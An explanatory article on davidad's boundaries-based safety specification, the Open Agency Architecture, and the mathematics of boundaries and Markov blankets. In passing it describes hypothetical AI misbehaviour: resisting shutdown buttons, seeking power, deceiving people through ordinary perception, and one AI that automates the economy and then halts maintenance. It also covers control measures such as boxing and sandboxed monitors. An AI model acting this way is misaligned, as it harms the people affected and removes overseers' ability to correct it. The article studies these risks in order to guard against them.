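# Davidad's boundaries-based safety specifications and the Open Agency Architecture

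## What did davidad propose, and why start with boundaries?

A safety specification is a formal statement of which futures are acceptable, precise enough for a computer to check a plan against it. In 2022 and 2023, David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", proposed such a specification for the first very powerful AI systems. Its core was respect for boundaries, the parts of the world that approximately separate the inside of a living system from its environment, as skin does for a person and a membrane does for a cell. People would not have to write down all of human values first. They would require the AI not to violate their boundaries and would work out the rest later.

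ARIA, the British research agency that later hired davidad to run its Safeguarded AI programme, describes him as a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he asked how to build an AI system that would help people end the "acute risk period" ethically, without introducing catastrophic risks worse than those they already faced. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an AI that kills everyone or takes permanent control, and nobody can reliably prevent it. He thought that aligning an AI with everything good and beautiful was a separate problem that could probably wait.

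He also deliberately assumed that when several learned functions fit a training objective equally well, training produces the one that is worst for human survival. Under that assumption, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety because a dangerous system could pass the same tests, so he wanted proofs.

Davidad proposed the plan when he was more pessimistic about the danger from AI. By 2026, in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he thought AI development was probably already heading towards systems that could end the acute risk period acceptably, though he put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent and called that unacceptable.

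### The Open Agency Architecture

The name Open Agency Architecture (OAA) comes from the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* against merging planning, decision-making, execution and auditing into a single opaque process. "Agency" here means something like a government agency, an organisation with separate offices. Davidad's version separates learning how the world works and what people want, planning based on both, and acting in real time. His precedent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game it plays and searches that model for good moves.

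The work starts with the world-model, a formal description of how the world may evolve. AI services that davidad called modellers draft pieces of it, and human experts review the drafts much as programmers review code. A version-control system records who has approved each piece and where reviewers still disagree. Some modellers look for mistakes by generating histories that the current model permits but that an expert would find very surprising. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, describes the result as a collection of models at many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards. Modelling a room that contains a chemistry experiment requires modelling the chemistry, but a coarser model is enough for most other rooms.

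For any action, the world-model gives a convex set of probability distributions over what happens next, meaning that every mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. The set is wide where science can't determine the probabilities. A policy has to do well under the worst distribution in the set, so its guarantee holds in the real world if the true distribution is in the set.

Next, people say what they want in the model's vocabulary. Other AI services, called elicitors, help them write their wishes formally and then look for loopholes, which are futures that satisfy every wish but that people would still hate. Kolly and Segerie's examples of wishes are that the system should not raise anyone's probability of dying and should not physically hurt anyone. Most of the wishes are prohibitions, though a few describe the job the system is there to do.

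Once both documents are ready, reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. During the search, a simulator supplies the worst cases it can construct. Model-checking then computes whether every behaviour the formal model allows satisfies a stated property. Powerful AI can speed up the checking by suggesting where to look. Davidad wanted an arrangement in which a bad suggestion could waste computing time but never get a false proof accepted. The resulting certificate is a bound on a probability, because nobody can prove that a freak coincidence will never cause a disaster.

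Stakeholders will have different preferences, so the search yields several policies, and a bargaining procedure picks one that can't be made better for one stakeholder without making it worse for another. People review that policy before deploying it. Once deployed, it works at a high level and delegates small tasks to narrower agents, with time limits at both levels. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the top level and a minute for a narrow agent, with rewards that turn negative once the time is up.

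In a comment under davidad's post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarized the scheme as a single theorem. The theorem states that, with high probability under every model in the set, a policy puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and has no other large-scale effect. If a policy hides a trick, some model in the set should expose it, and the proof fails. Soares noted that the scheme depends on the set being wide enough to contain a model that exposes any trick, yet narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. He thought that if such a set can exist for the Earth, a toy version should exist too, and somebody should be able to demonstrate it. By his account, davidad agreed and had the demonstration on his list.

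Davidad told Kolly and Segerie that the world-model would be one of humanity's largest science projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer of their post found the comparison very implausible and doubted that the method could certify even a robot factory. Kolly and Segerie also reported that verification methods could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but still worked only in simple environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

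Davidad answered such doubts by saying that a failure would show up before deployment, so the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is persuasive for the checker, because nobody deploys a policy if the checker can't find a proof. It is less persuasive for the specification. If the specification has a loophole, the checker can produce a valid proof of the wrong thing, and only the reviewers and the elicitors that search for loopholes could notice.

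### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

So a great deal depends on whether a good enough specification exists. Davidad conjectured that it does, and called the conjecture the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). Take a trajectory to be a finite history of the world as the world-model describes it. The hypothesis is that there exists a set of features of such trajectories, understandable to humans and taking values in (−∞, 0], for which two things hold:

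- people can be reasonably confident that all the features being near 0 implies a high probability of existential safety;
- it is feasible, with high probability and with scientifically accessible technologies, to hold all the features at 0.

A feature at 0 means that nothing of that kind has gone wrong, and 0 is the highest possible score. Since every feature has to be near 0, a policy cannot make up for a violation in one place with a benefit in another.

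A footnote qualifies the second condition. For a fixed period after deployment, while the agent is building planetary-scale infrastructure, the features would measure only the counterfactual effect of the agent's own actions. If a war would have killed a thousand people whether or not the agent acted, those deaths would not lower its score in that period, but deaths caused by its construction work would. Without an allowance like this, no policy could score near 0 at the start, because people would go on harming one another as they do now.

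Davidad placed the property he was after, which he labelled Q, in a chain of implications:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and let their wishes converge. Q is weaker than CEV, because a future that honours all the principles of CEV also satisfies Q, but many futures that satisfy Q fall short of CEV, such as drab ones or ones with mediocre art. It is stronger than "don't kill everyone", because an AI that kept every human alive in a cell would obey that rule but violate Q. Davidad called the distance between "don't kill everyone" and CEV a "vast moral gulf" and found it quite plausible that some natural property lies within it. He expected Q to be a conjunction of many conditions, including a minimum standard of living,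 such as access to enough resources for at least the life a person had before. He drew an analogy to law, which has reduced harm in the world by drawing increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad.

Under this chain, Q follows from everything that CEV would endorse, so Q cannot forbid anything that CEV would require. A rule against piercing skin fails this test because it would forbid surgery, which people want.

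Accounts differ on how long Q would have to hold. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad hopes to find conditions that keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution turns up. They also report his comparison with hearing, that you can know your ears are safe below 80 decibels without understanding music. But in davidad's own post, the founding coalition can set the time limit of the top-level policy at "some number of decades". These are very different demands on a short list of prohibitions, and Kolly and Segerie thought it risky to rely on a partial solution for decades.

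### The night-watchman and the case for boundaries

Davidad had sketched the contents of such a list a few months earlier. In tweets from August 2022, he suggested that a "night-watchman" should follow the acute risk period. This would be an AI with no rival that guarantees its citizens, who might include AIs, a baseline of security and does nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the night-watchman would stop them from going to war. He also acknowledged that a single failure of the night-watchman's robustness would lose everything.

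He gave its utility function in words. It is the minimum, over all citizens, of the extent to which others violate a citizen's boundaries (0 for no violation, negative otherwise) and the extent to which the citizen falls short of baseline access to natural resources. On the plainest reading, with *bᵢ* for citizen *i*'s boundary score and *rᵢ* for the resource score, neither of them ever above 0:

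U = minᵢ min(*bᵢ*, *rᵢ*)

In a toy example with invented numbers, three citizens have values of 0, −0.1 and −3, each the lower of that citizen's two scores. The utility is the lowest of these values, −3. Lifting the second citizen from −0.1 to 0 leaves the utility at −3, while lifting the third from −3 to −1 raises it to −1, so only helping the worst-off citizen increases it. Likewise, harming the first citizen doesn't lower the night-watchman's utility unless that citizen falls below −3.

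In a January 2023 comment, davidad wrote that his favourite target at the time, "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", was "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. Human values depend on the particulars of one species, and a machine with its own way of dividing up the world might have no matching concept. Davidad hoped that boundaries would be a natural abstraction, a concept that very different learners arrive at because it captures real structure in the world. A property defined in terms of boundaries could then keep its meaning when translated into what he called "alien and shifting predictive ontologies". His optimism came from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who were trying to define boundaries mathematically.

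The other candidate was corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. Davidad called it "anti-natural" and "buck-passing". It is anti-natural because an agent with almost any goal does better at that goal by staying switched on. It passes the buck because a corrigible AI leaves whoever controls it to decide what it should do, and that person may want something terrible. A rule against violating boundaries itself sets some limits on what the AI should do, whoever controls it.

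The phrase "MVP morality", which often goes with these ideas, comes from Chris Lakin's May 2023 post *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, not from davidad. Lakin borrowed the start-up term "minimum viable product" for the smallest piece of ethics that a first powerful AI would need. Boundaries appealed to him because they explain what is wrong with many actions whose wrongness is otherwise hard to pin down, and because they look possible to formalise. But he disagreed with simply tasking an AI to minimise violations. Davidad commented that the post gave "a fine picture of my current best hope for deontic sufficiency", and added that doing better would be great. His endorsement applies to the original text, which Lakin simplified heavily that September. Lakin also changed the title, and his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists the post with "a bare-bones morality"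 in place of "an MVP morality".

In August 2023, davidad published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, whose thirteen entries explain how the whole architecture was supposed to address the field's standard worries. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) still uses the list to classify research agendas. To deal with the fragility of human values, davidad proposed to "de-pessimize" by specifying the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps along with a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, which would give people more time to solve the harder problem. He conceded that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify. He also proposed a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button, because an AI might have reason to stop people from pressing a button.

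His treatment of power-seeking is more complicated. An agent that maximises its probability of success can nearly always gain a little by acquiring more power. Davidad would therefore cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98 per cent, so that a plan to seize a continent and reach 99.9 per cent would score no better than a modest plan that reaches 98. He would also penalise divergence from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI. That penalty creates a perverse incentive to keep everything, including people, on the predicted course. To remove this incentive, he would keep the world-model highly uncertain about human behaviour, which should make leaving people alone the most effective way to limit divergence. The list does not define "divergence", and this step is hard to assess until someone does.

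Davidad introduces boundaries under the ninth problem, that superintelligent systems might bargain with one another over their goals and humans could not take part as equals. His solution was to keep such systems in a box and extract only plans that cover bounded tasks over finite periods and verifiably meet safety criteria "that include not violating the natural boundaries of humans". This would not require any AI to value humans as ends in themselves. In *Safety First*, Lakin later described the underlying bet that avoiding terrible outcomes and getting everything we want may be separable goals. Davidad replied that he could "hardly fail to endorse" the post, since it consisted mostly of quotations from him.

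### What davidad wanted from boundaries

By early 2024 several people were using the word "boundaries" for different purposes. In Lakin and davidad's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin asked davidad what he wanted from the idea and put four claims to him. The first was that davidad meant the boundaries around moral patients, chiefly humans, and to some degree those around animals, plants and perhaps institutions. The second was that locating and protecting the important boundaries would deliver much, but not all, of what "safety" ought to mean. The third was that doing so might be possible, for instance with Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that, once known, make the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent. The fourth was that a full specification would also need a few other items, such as clean air and clean water, that boundaries do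 not obviously cover.

Davidad accepted all four claims, remarking that the one about moral patients was right "to first order". He thought boundaries might also help in building the world-model, because an AI whose basic vocabulary included them would be more likely to represent moral patients. His acceptance of the last claim shows that his bet on "sufficiency" was that boundaries would suffice as the centre of some short list of conditions, rather than alone.

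Davidad told Lakin that his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", against excluding humans from cooperation. He took this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. Lakin could see how boundaries relate to harm and autonomy, but not to cooperation. Davidad suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world-model, then defining a cooperative game with those humans as players, even if the AI can predict their inner workings so well that it would more naturally treat them like scripted characters in a video game. He said he had not thought much about this direction.

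Davidad recognised that his scheme did not account for consent. A patient may consent to surgery to remove a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Critch's idea of boundary protocols, rules by which an agent can consent to having its boundary crossed, would handle this case, and davidad thought it would be strictly better than his own scheme if it worked. He relied on Critch for the mathematics of boundaries themselves, and did not see how to fill in the mathematics of the protocols.

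## How is a boundary defined mathematically, and can one be found in the world?

The mathematics that davidad borrowed began with a criticism of bargaining theory, which studies which deal two parties will or should reach. Its standard solutions start from a disagreement point, the pay-offs that the parties get if talks fail. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argued that the theory doesn't determine this point or keep it fixed during the talks. Suppose two people are dividing £100, value money in proportion to its amount, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, gives them £50 each. If one of them can credibly threaten to do £20 of damage to the other's house if talks fail, the same formula gives the threatener £60.

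A home that nobody may attack gives each party a stable fallback. Critch therefore proposed that the boundaries of living systems, such as membranes, skins, fences and national borders, could help determine disagreement points. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that biologists and the neuroscientist Karl Friston had long understood that living systems need boundaries. Critch agreed and replied that his complaint was that economics and game theory had not incorporated the idea.

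### The definition

In October 2022, Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defined a living system by four conditions:

- it is a part of the world;
- one of its subsystems, the boundary, approximately separates another, the viscera, from causal contact with the rest of the world;
- the boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward;
- the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

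To make this precise, he treats the world as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. He splits the complete state of the world at time *t* into viscera Vₜ, active boundary Aₜ, passive boundary Pₜ and environment Eₜ, so that each world state corresponds to exactly one combination of the four. For a person, V might include the state of the brain, A the movements of the hands and P the light falling on the retina. The four parts are features of the world's state and need not be separate regions of space.

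A perfect boundary rules out four of the sixteen possible direct influences from one time step to the next:

| Influence from | on next V | on next A | on next P | on next E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |

The environment can reach the viscera only through perceptions, and the viscera can reach the environment only through actions. Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and he measures the inward leak as infiltration:

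Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world, and Agg combines the time steps into one number, for instance by taking their average or maximum. I is conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits the present environment adds to a prediction of the system's next viscera and actions, for somebody who already knows its present viscera, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure for the outward leak:

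Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

The part about making decisions also requires a decision rule, which takes (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) and returns probabilities for the next viscera and actions, (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁), without using the environment's state, Eₜ. If such a rule predicts the system perfectly, learning Eₜ can't improve the prediction, so infiltration must be zero.

The best possible rule has an error exactly equal to the infiltration at that step if the error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that occur. This divergence is a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. A low error means that the rule predicts what the system does, not that the system decides well. For the rule to keep fitting, the system must also avoid choices that destroy it as a decision-maker, which is how self-preservation enters the definition.

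### A worked example

In a simple example, V, A, P and E are one bit each. At every step, E and P are new, independent coin flips, and A never changes. The next V copies E with probability ε and P otherwise. Since A is constant and the current V has no effect on what follows, infiltration reduces to I(Vₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Pₜ).

Somebody who knows only P expects the next V to differ from it with probability ε/2, because a copy of E differs from P half the time. The remaining uncertainty is h(ε/2), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy. Somebody who also knows E has no uncertainty when E and P agree. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the uncertainty is h(ε). Infiltration is the difference:

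Infil = h(ε/2) − ½h(ε)

The information that reaches the viscera from the environment without passing through perception is 0 bits at ε = 0, when the creature responds only to its perceptions. It rises to about 0.052 bits at ε = 0.1, about 0.31 at ε = 0.5, and 1 bit at ε = 1, when the environment sets the viscera directly.

The result also depends on φ. If E were 0 in every history, infiltration would be zero even at ε = 1, because a variable that never changes carries no information. The creature would still be just as exposed, since the first change in E would pass straight into its viscera. Low infiltration when E rarely changes is therefore weak evidence of a sound boundary, and whoever applies the formula has to choose which histories to count.

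Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, turned the measure into a moral criterion by defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. His example is a bacterium, which takes things in through its gates and ion channels but "wants" nothing to pierce its membrane. He acknowledged that people leak all the time, since airborne viruses get in without their control and their brain waves spread outward. A safety specification built on this definition must therefore allow some infiltration, but neither Critch nor Lakin supplied a threshold for how much.

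### Agents that move

The formulas require the world to be already divided into V, A, P and E. In November 2023, the researcher Abram Demski published an argument, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets cannot be used to find this division for most agents.

The argument starts from a causal graph in which each node is the state of a small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes that separates those inside it from those outside. This works for a stone, or anything else that moves on a predictable path, because one can draw a tube around its path through space and time. But suppose a grasshopper jumps left when a shadow falls on it and right when none does. If the blanket encloses both landing places, one of them will contain only grass. If it encloses just one, the grasshopper will be outside its own boundary in some histories.

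Watching which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't solve the problem, because a Markov blanket is a property of the probability distribution before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once all the values are known, every variable is trivially independent of the others. A graph could instead have a node for "the grasshopper at noon", wherever it happens to be, but whoever builds that graph has already located the grasshopper and doesn't need the blanket to find it.

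John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket can be any random variable, not just a set of nodes in a graph, as long as the inside and outside are independent once its value is known. The variable may be a complicated function of the whole physical state, such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is". Wentworth still thought that the simplest set-up lacked some account of where the agent is. In a comment on Lakin's post, he called the problem of moving agents tricky and said he had no full answer.

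Demski conceded the point and added a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he pointed out that Critch needs causal structure to call some features inputs and others outputs. Without the assumption, an arbitrary random variable might give independence but no direction of influence. Causal abstraction might recover that direction. This would involve building a high-level model containing the grasshopper and mapping the physical states onto it, so that intervening on the physical model and then mapping gives the same result as mapping first and then intervening.

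The argument doesn't undermine Critch's definition, because his V, A, P and E are already features of the whole world state rather than fixed places. But the definition doesn't include a procedure for choosing those features, and davidad's hope that very different learners would arrive at the same boundaries depends on there being one.

### The clock and the two-way split

Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a related way of dividing the world into agent and environment. He commented under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that it was his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, but he thought two of its main choices were wrong.

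Critch and Garrabrant discussed how to split the boundary into active and passive features when both sides control the same feature. In a handshake, for example, both people control the pressure on each palm. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant answered that one can always force a split by definition, but the resulting categories may not be natural. He suggested letting the two parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive part would be the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment.

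He also objected that the results of Critch's formulas depend on the length of the time step, because they compare the whole world at time *t* with the whole world at *t* + 1. Suppose a lamp comes on and the signal travels from the lamp to the eye and on to the brain within a single step. The environment at time *t* then predicts the brain's next state better than the perceptions at time *t* do, so the formula counts ordinary sight as infiltration. Shorter steps would fix this case, but Critch left the choice of step for later work.

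Davidad called the global clock "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* and preferred a partial order of causal precedence. In this order, one event comes before another only if the first can influence the second, and some pairs of events have no order. Wentworth had argued similarly in *Against Time in Agent Models*, because an agent is spread out in space and many things happen in it in parallel. With a partial order, one can ask whether every causal path into the viscera passes through the boundary, however long it takes. Garrabrant wanted to remove time from the foundations of the definition altogether. Davidad thought this was even better and might be necessary, though harder to work out.

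After seeing an early draft of Critch's post, Garrabrant wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), which raised a concern about starting from physical objects. He argued that the world does not come already divided into atoms and larger things, and that an algorithm or a meme has no location in space to draw a line around. Critch replied that he wanted his concept to cover such cases too, including social boundaries, and Garrabrant agreed with the wording Critch proposed. This makes the concept more general, but it also gives a search more candidate boundaries to consider.

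### Looking for boundaries in data

Lakin suggested that an AI might locate people's blankets by causal discovery, inferring from data what causes what. He had in mind the method in *Discovering Agents*, a DeepMind paper that defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a thermostat's designer would rewire it if its switch turned on a cooler instead of a heater, whereas nobody expects a falling stone to adapt to a change in what it hits. The paper derives an algorithm that detects agents from data under certain assumptions, but the user has to supply the variables. Lakin asked a member of the research group whether the algorithm could find agents in the real world, and his impression of the answer was "yeah possibly".

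Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to do without labelled variables. His program takes recordings of many variables over time and discards the variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest by how much information they share and tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

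Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents, which were simple controllers in a shared environment. It could pick out agents in this setting, but he reported three difficulties:

- When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one.
- It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places responding to the same sunlight.
- It misclassified variables that rarely changed, so he altered the simulated agents to make such changes less rare.

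The mergers are a serious problem for davidad's purpose, because people constantly trade, talk and share resources, and a specification that treated two of them as a single agent would not protect either from the other. Allowing more leakage might keep them separate, but the result would then depend on how much the user allows. Zarncke also noted that the search grows combinatorially with the number of variables, that a hidden common cause can distort its results, and that nobody can observe the inside of a human in enough detail. He wrote that the method does not yet discover agents in real-world data.

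*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) addresses moving boundaries. It works within Friston's free energy principle, which describes persisting things as if they acted to keep surprise low. Critch rejects that description, partly because he thinks many organisms settle for good enough instead of minimising anything. The paper's algorithm labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment. An element must belong to the boundary before it can pass from environment to object. Because the labels can change over time, a flame can remain one object while it burns along a fuse and uses up new material.

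Allowing blankets to move makes the number of candidates much larger. Every element has a Markov blanket at every moment, and finding even fixed blankets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Beck and Ramstead therefore added a principle of parsimony and looked for the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each simulation and reported the run that scored best.

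The algorithm produced two common answers for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. In one, the swinging balls were the object and the resting balls the environment, with a boundary that existed only during collisions. In the other, the resting balls were the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Both match ways people see the toy. On 200 simulated flames, the best solution labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the object vanished when the flame went out. Some other runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

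The example closest to an organism was a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five. One was the initial disorder, two were the membrane before and after it grew rotating arms, and two were the nucleus in its loose and tight forms. The algorithm found real structure without a description of what to look for, but it treated the membrane as a new object when its shape changed. A specification that protects a person for decades has to identify them as the same person throughout. Beck and Ramstead also warned that their version can't be relied on for prediction because it assumes linear dynamics. Davidad's checker would have to locate people in futures that nobody has observed.

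A thin boundary may not screen off the inside of a lifelike system from the outside. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) tested this on simulated chemical spots that grow and copy themselves. Knowing the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge removed about 38 per cent of the linear dependence between inside and outside, but nonlinear dependence appeared to increase. Knowing the concentration at the edge removed only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence. A band about as thick as the spot's radius did screen off the inside, but a similar band would do so around any region of the chemical field, so passing the test does not show that the band encloses an organism.

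Some researchers conclude that data alone never determine a single boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries and that the choice among them can change important quantities, such as the agent's best policy. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) accordingly has the experimenter specify the boundary at the start. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to product design, where the designer's requirements help determine the boundary, and determine it entirely if the data are uninformative.

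*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the concept of a Markov blanket. A cell makes and repairs its membrane, while a Markov blanket is a statistical structure relative to a model and cannot explain why the membrane exists. Critch's fourth condition was meant to capture something like this self-maintenance, and it might rule out the Gray–Scott experiment's arbitrary regions. But the algorithms of Zarncke and of Beck and Ramstead don't test for it. They look for statistical separation, and Beck and Ramstead's also looks for simplicity. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence against Critch's full definition than against the part people have managed to compute.

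Davidad's plan doesn't strictly require a machine to discover people in raw data. In his exchange with Lakin, he said he mainly intended humans to help build the world-model's vocabulary, perhaps with boundaries as a layer of interpretation on top. The modellers could then mark which variables belong to a person. That would avoid much of the search problem, but the protection would depend on whether they marked the right variables, and the boundaries would no longer be something any sufficiently capable learner finds for itself.

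## Would respecting boundaries keep people safe, and what would it wrongly forbid?

### Harm that crosses no boundary

Critch's infiltration measures the information that reaches a person's inside without passing through their perceptions. It is zero whenever everything that affects them comes in through the senses, as lies do. If the viscera of the one-bit creature in the worked example always copy its last perception, a manipulator who chooses what it perceives determines its inner state one step later. Infiltration is still 0 bits, because the perception accounts for everything that happens inside.

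A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* put the objection in terms of computer security, where an attack surface is the set of channels through which a system accepts input. The commenter wrote that knowing an attacker can hijack you only through your attack surface, and not through some unnoticed side channel, "doesn't help very much". The commenter also thought an attacker might not even need to send a message, because someone who works hard at modelling a dangerous opponent could come up with the hijacking idea themselves. The only simple protection the commenter offered was to live as a sealed computation with no input, perhaps until one was mature enough to handle it. Lakin agreed with the objection and hoped that a later proposal of his would address it.

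Davidad addressed such cases in January 2024, replying under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) to a reader who asked what counts as "piercing" a boundary and listed seven test cases. His definition compares two kinds of model of a person, which divide up the world in the same way. In the first, influence enters only through perception, while in the second it may cross the boundary anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to those of the best model of the second kind, than they would have been without the action.

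| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the usual flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | A separate goal has to secure food |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not a counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
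| Giving someone free food they would have bought | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by an ad | Definitely not | The trader did not corrupt the tendency that the trade exploits |
| Showing them the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works like ordinary human persuasion |

The first model here describes typical people in typical conditions. A superstimulus, a sight or sound that affects people far more strongly than anything they normally encounter, therefore counts as piercing even though it enters through the eyes or ears. This catches some manipulation with zero infiltration, but it makes ordinary life the standard. Davidad noted that pouring more concrete around someone already imprisoned adds no prediction error, and that familiar advertising passes although it is "already pretty bad". He called this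 a weak point of the concept and wanted separate criteria for psychological harm.

Davidad suggested two ways to address deception by AI systems. The first was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Sandboxed supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The second was a formal criterion for deception, which requires modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world. Davidad conceded that such modelling is not entirely accurate science. A reader replied that a ban on communication was probably not an option, since states and advertisers already use such systems to influence people. A ban is also hard to reconcile with the Open Agency Architecture, in which people have to read and approve what a powerful system has produced.

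Physical harm can also go uncounted. Air that was equally poisonous in every history the model considers would add nothing to infiltration. For cases like the destroyed food, davidad wanted to add a few positive goals to the prohibitions, such as supplying food and keeping air and water clean. Another reply suggested extending people's boundaries to include their property, but somebody pointed out that most people's food sources belong to a farmer.

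A longer comment under Lakin's post describes a harm that no list of physical necessities would cover. Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he has an AI create minds that Steve would care about and hurt them where Steve will never hear of it. This changes nothing inside Steve and requires no information taken from inside him, because Bob remembers him well enough to know which minds to create. The commenter accepts that designers could rule out this case, but argues that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find other ways that no human had thought of. The commenter would prefer an AI that doesn't want to hurt Steve, which might be achieved by giving each person real influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. Davidad can't dismiss this objection by saying that his AI wouldn't be malicious, because his plan assumes the worst about what training produces.

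Another reader generalised the point into a dilemma. Any definition of a boundary either leaves easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it, or covers so much that everybody pierces everybody else's boundaries all the time. In the second case, implied consent determines which actions are allowed, and the boundary adds nothing. Somebody objected, fairly, that the reader had asserted this for all possible definitions without showing it, but the dilemma describes the definitions proposed so far quite well.

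A comment under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* makes the broadest claim, that no finite set of rules ensures survival. The commenter imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops all maintenance. Everyone dies, although the AI never touches anyone. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but this doesn't help if it promised nothing. Davidad's positive goals would cover the case as long as they required the supply of food and water to continue. The commenter based the general claim on the argument that no single theory describes ethical behaviour completely, but a specification meant to keep people alive for a limited period doesn't need to describe it completely.

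### Crossing with consent

Strict protection of boundaries would also forbid things that people want. Kolly and Segerie quote davidad as saying that his architecture probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer grows inside the Markov blanket and intervening would conflict with preserving the boundary. He thought it could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. It's also unclear whether every infection violates a boundary. A reader of Lakin's post observed that many viruses don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in as it does nutrients. The reader couldn't distinguish viruses from nutrients without mentioning what the cell prefers, but Critch and Lakin want boundaries to be more basic than preferences.

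Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing raised further cases in a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* He asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much of a toxin one person may give another, given that everybody breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol. He suggested letting law and custom settle some boundaries, which would also make it easier to deploy an open agency architecture under existing rules. But boundaries that vary by country are not the natural abstraction that davidad hoped every capable learner would find.

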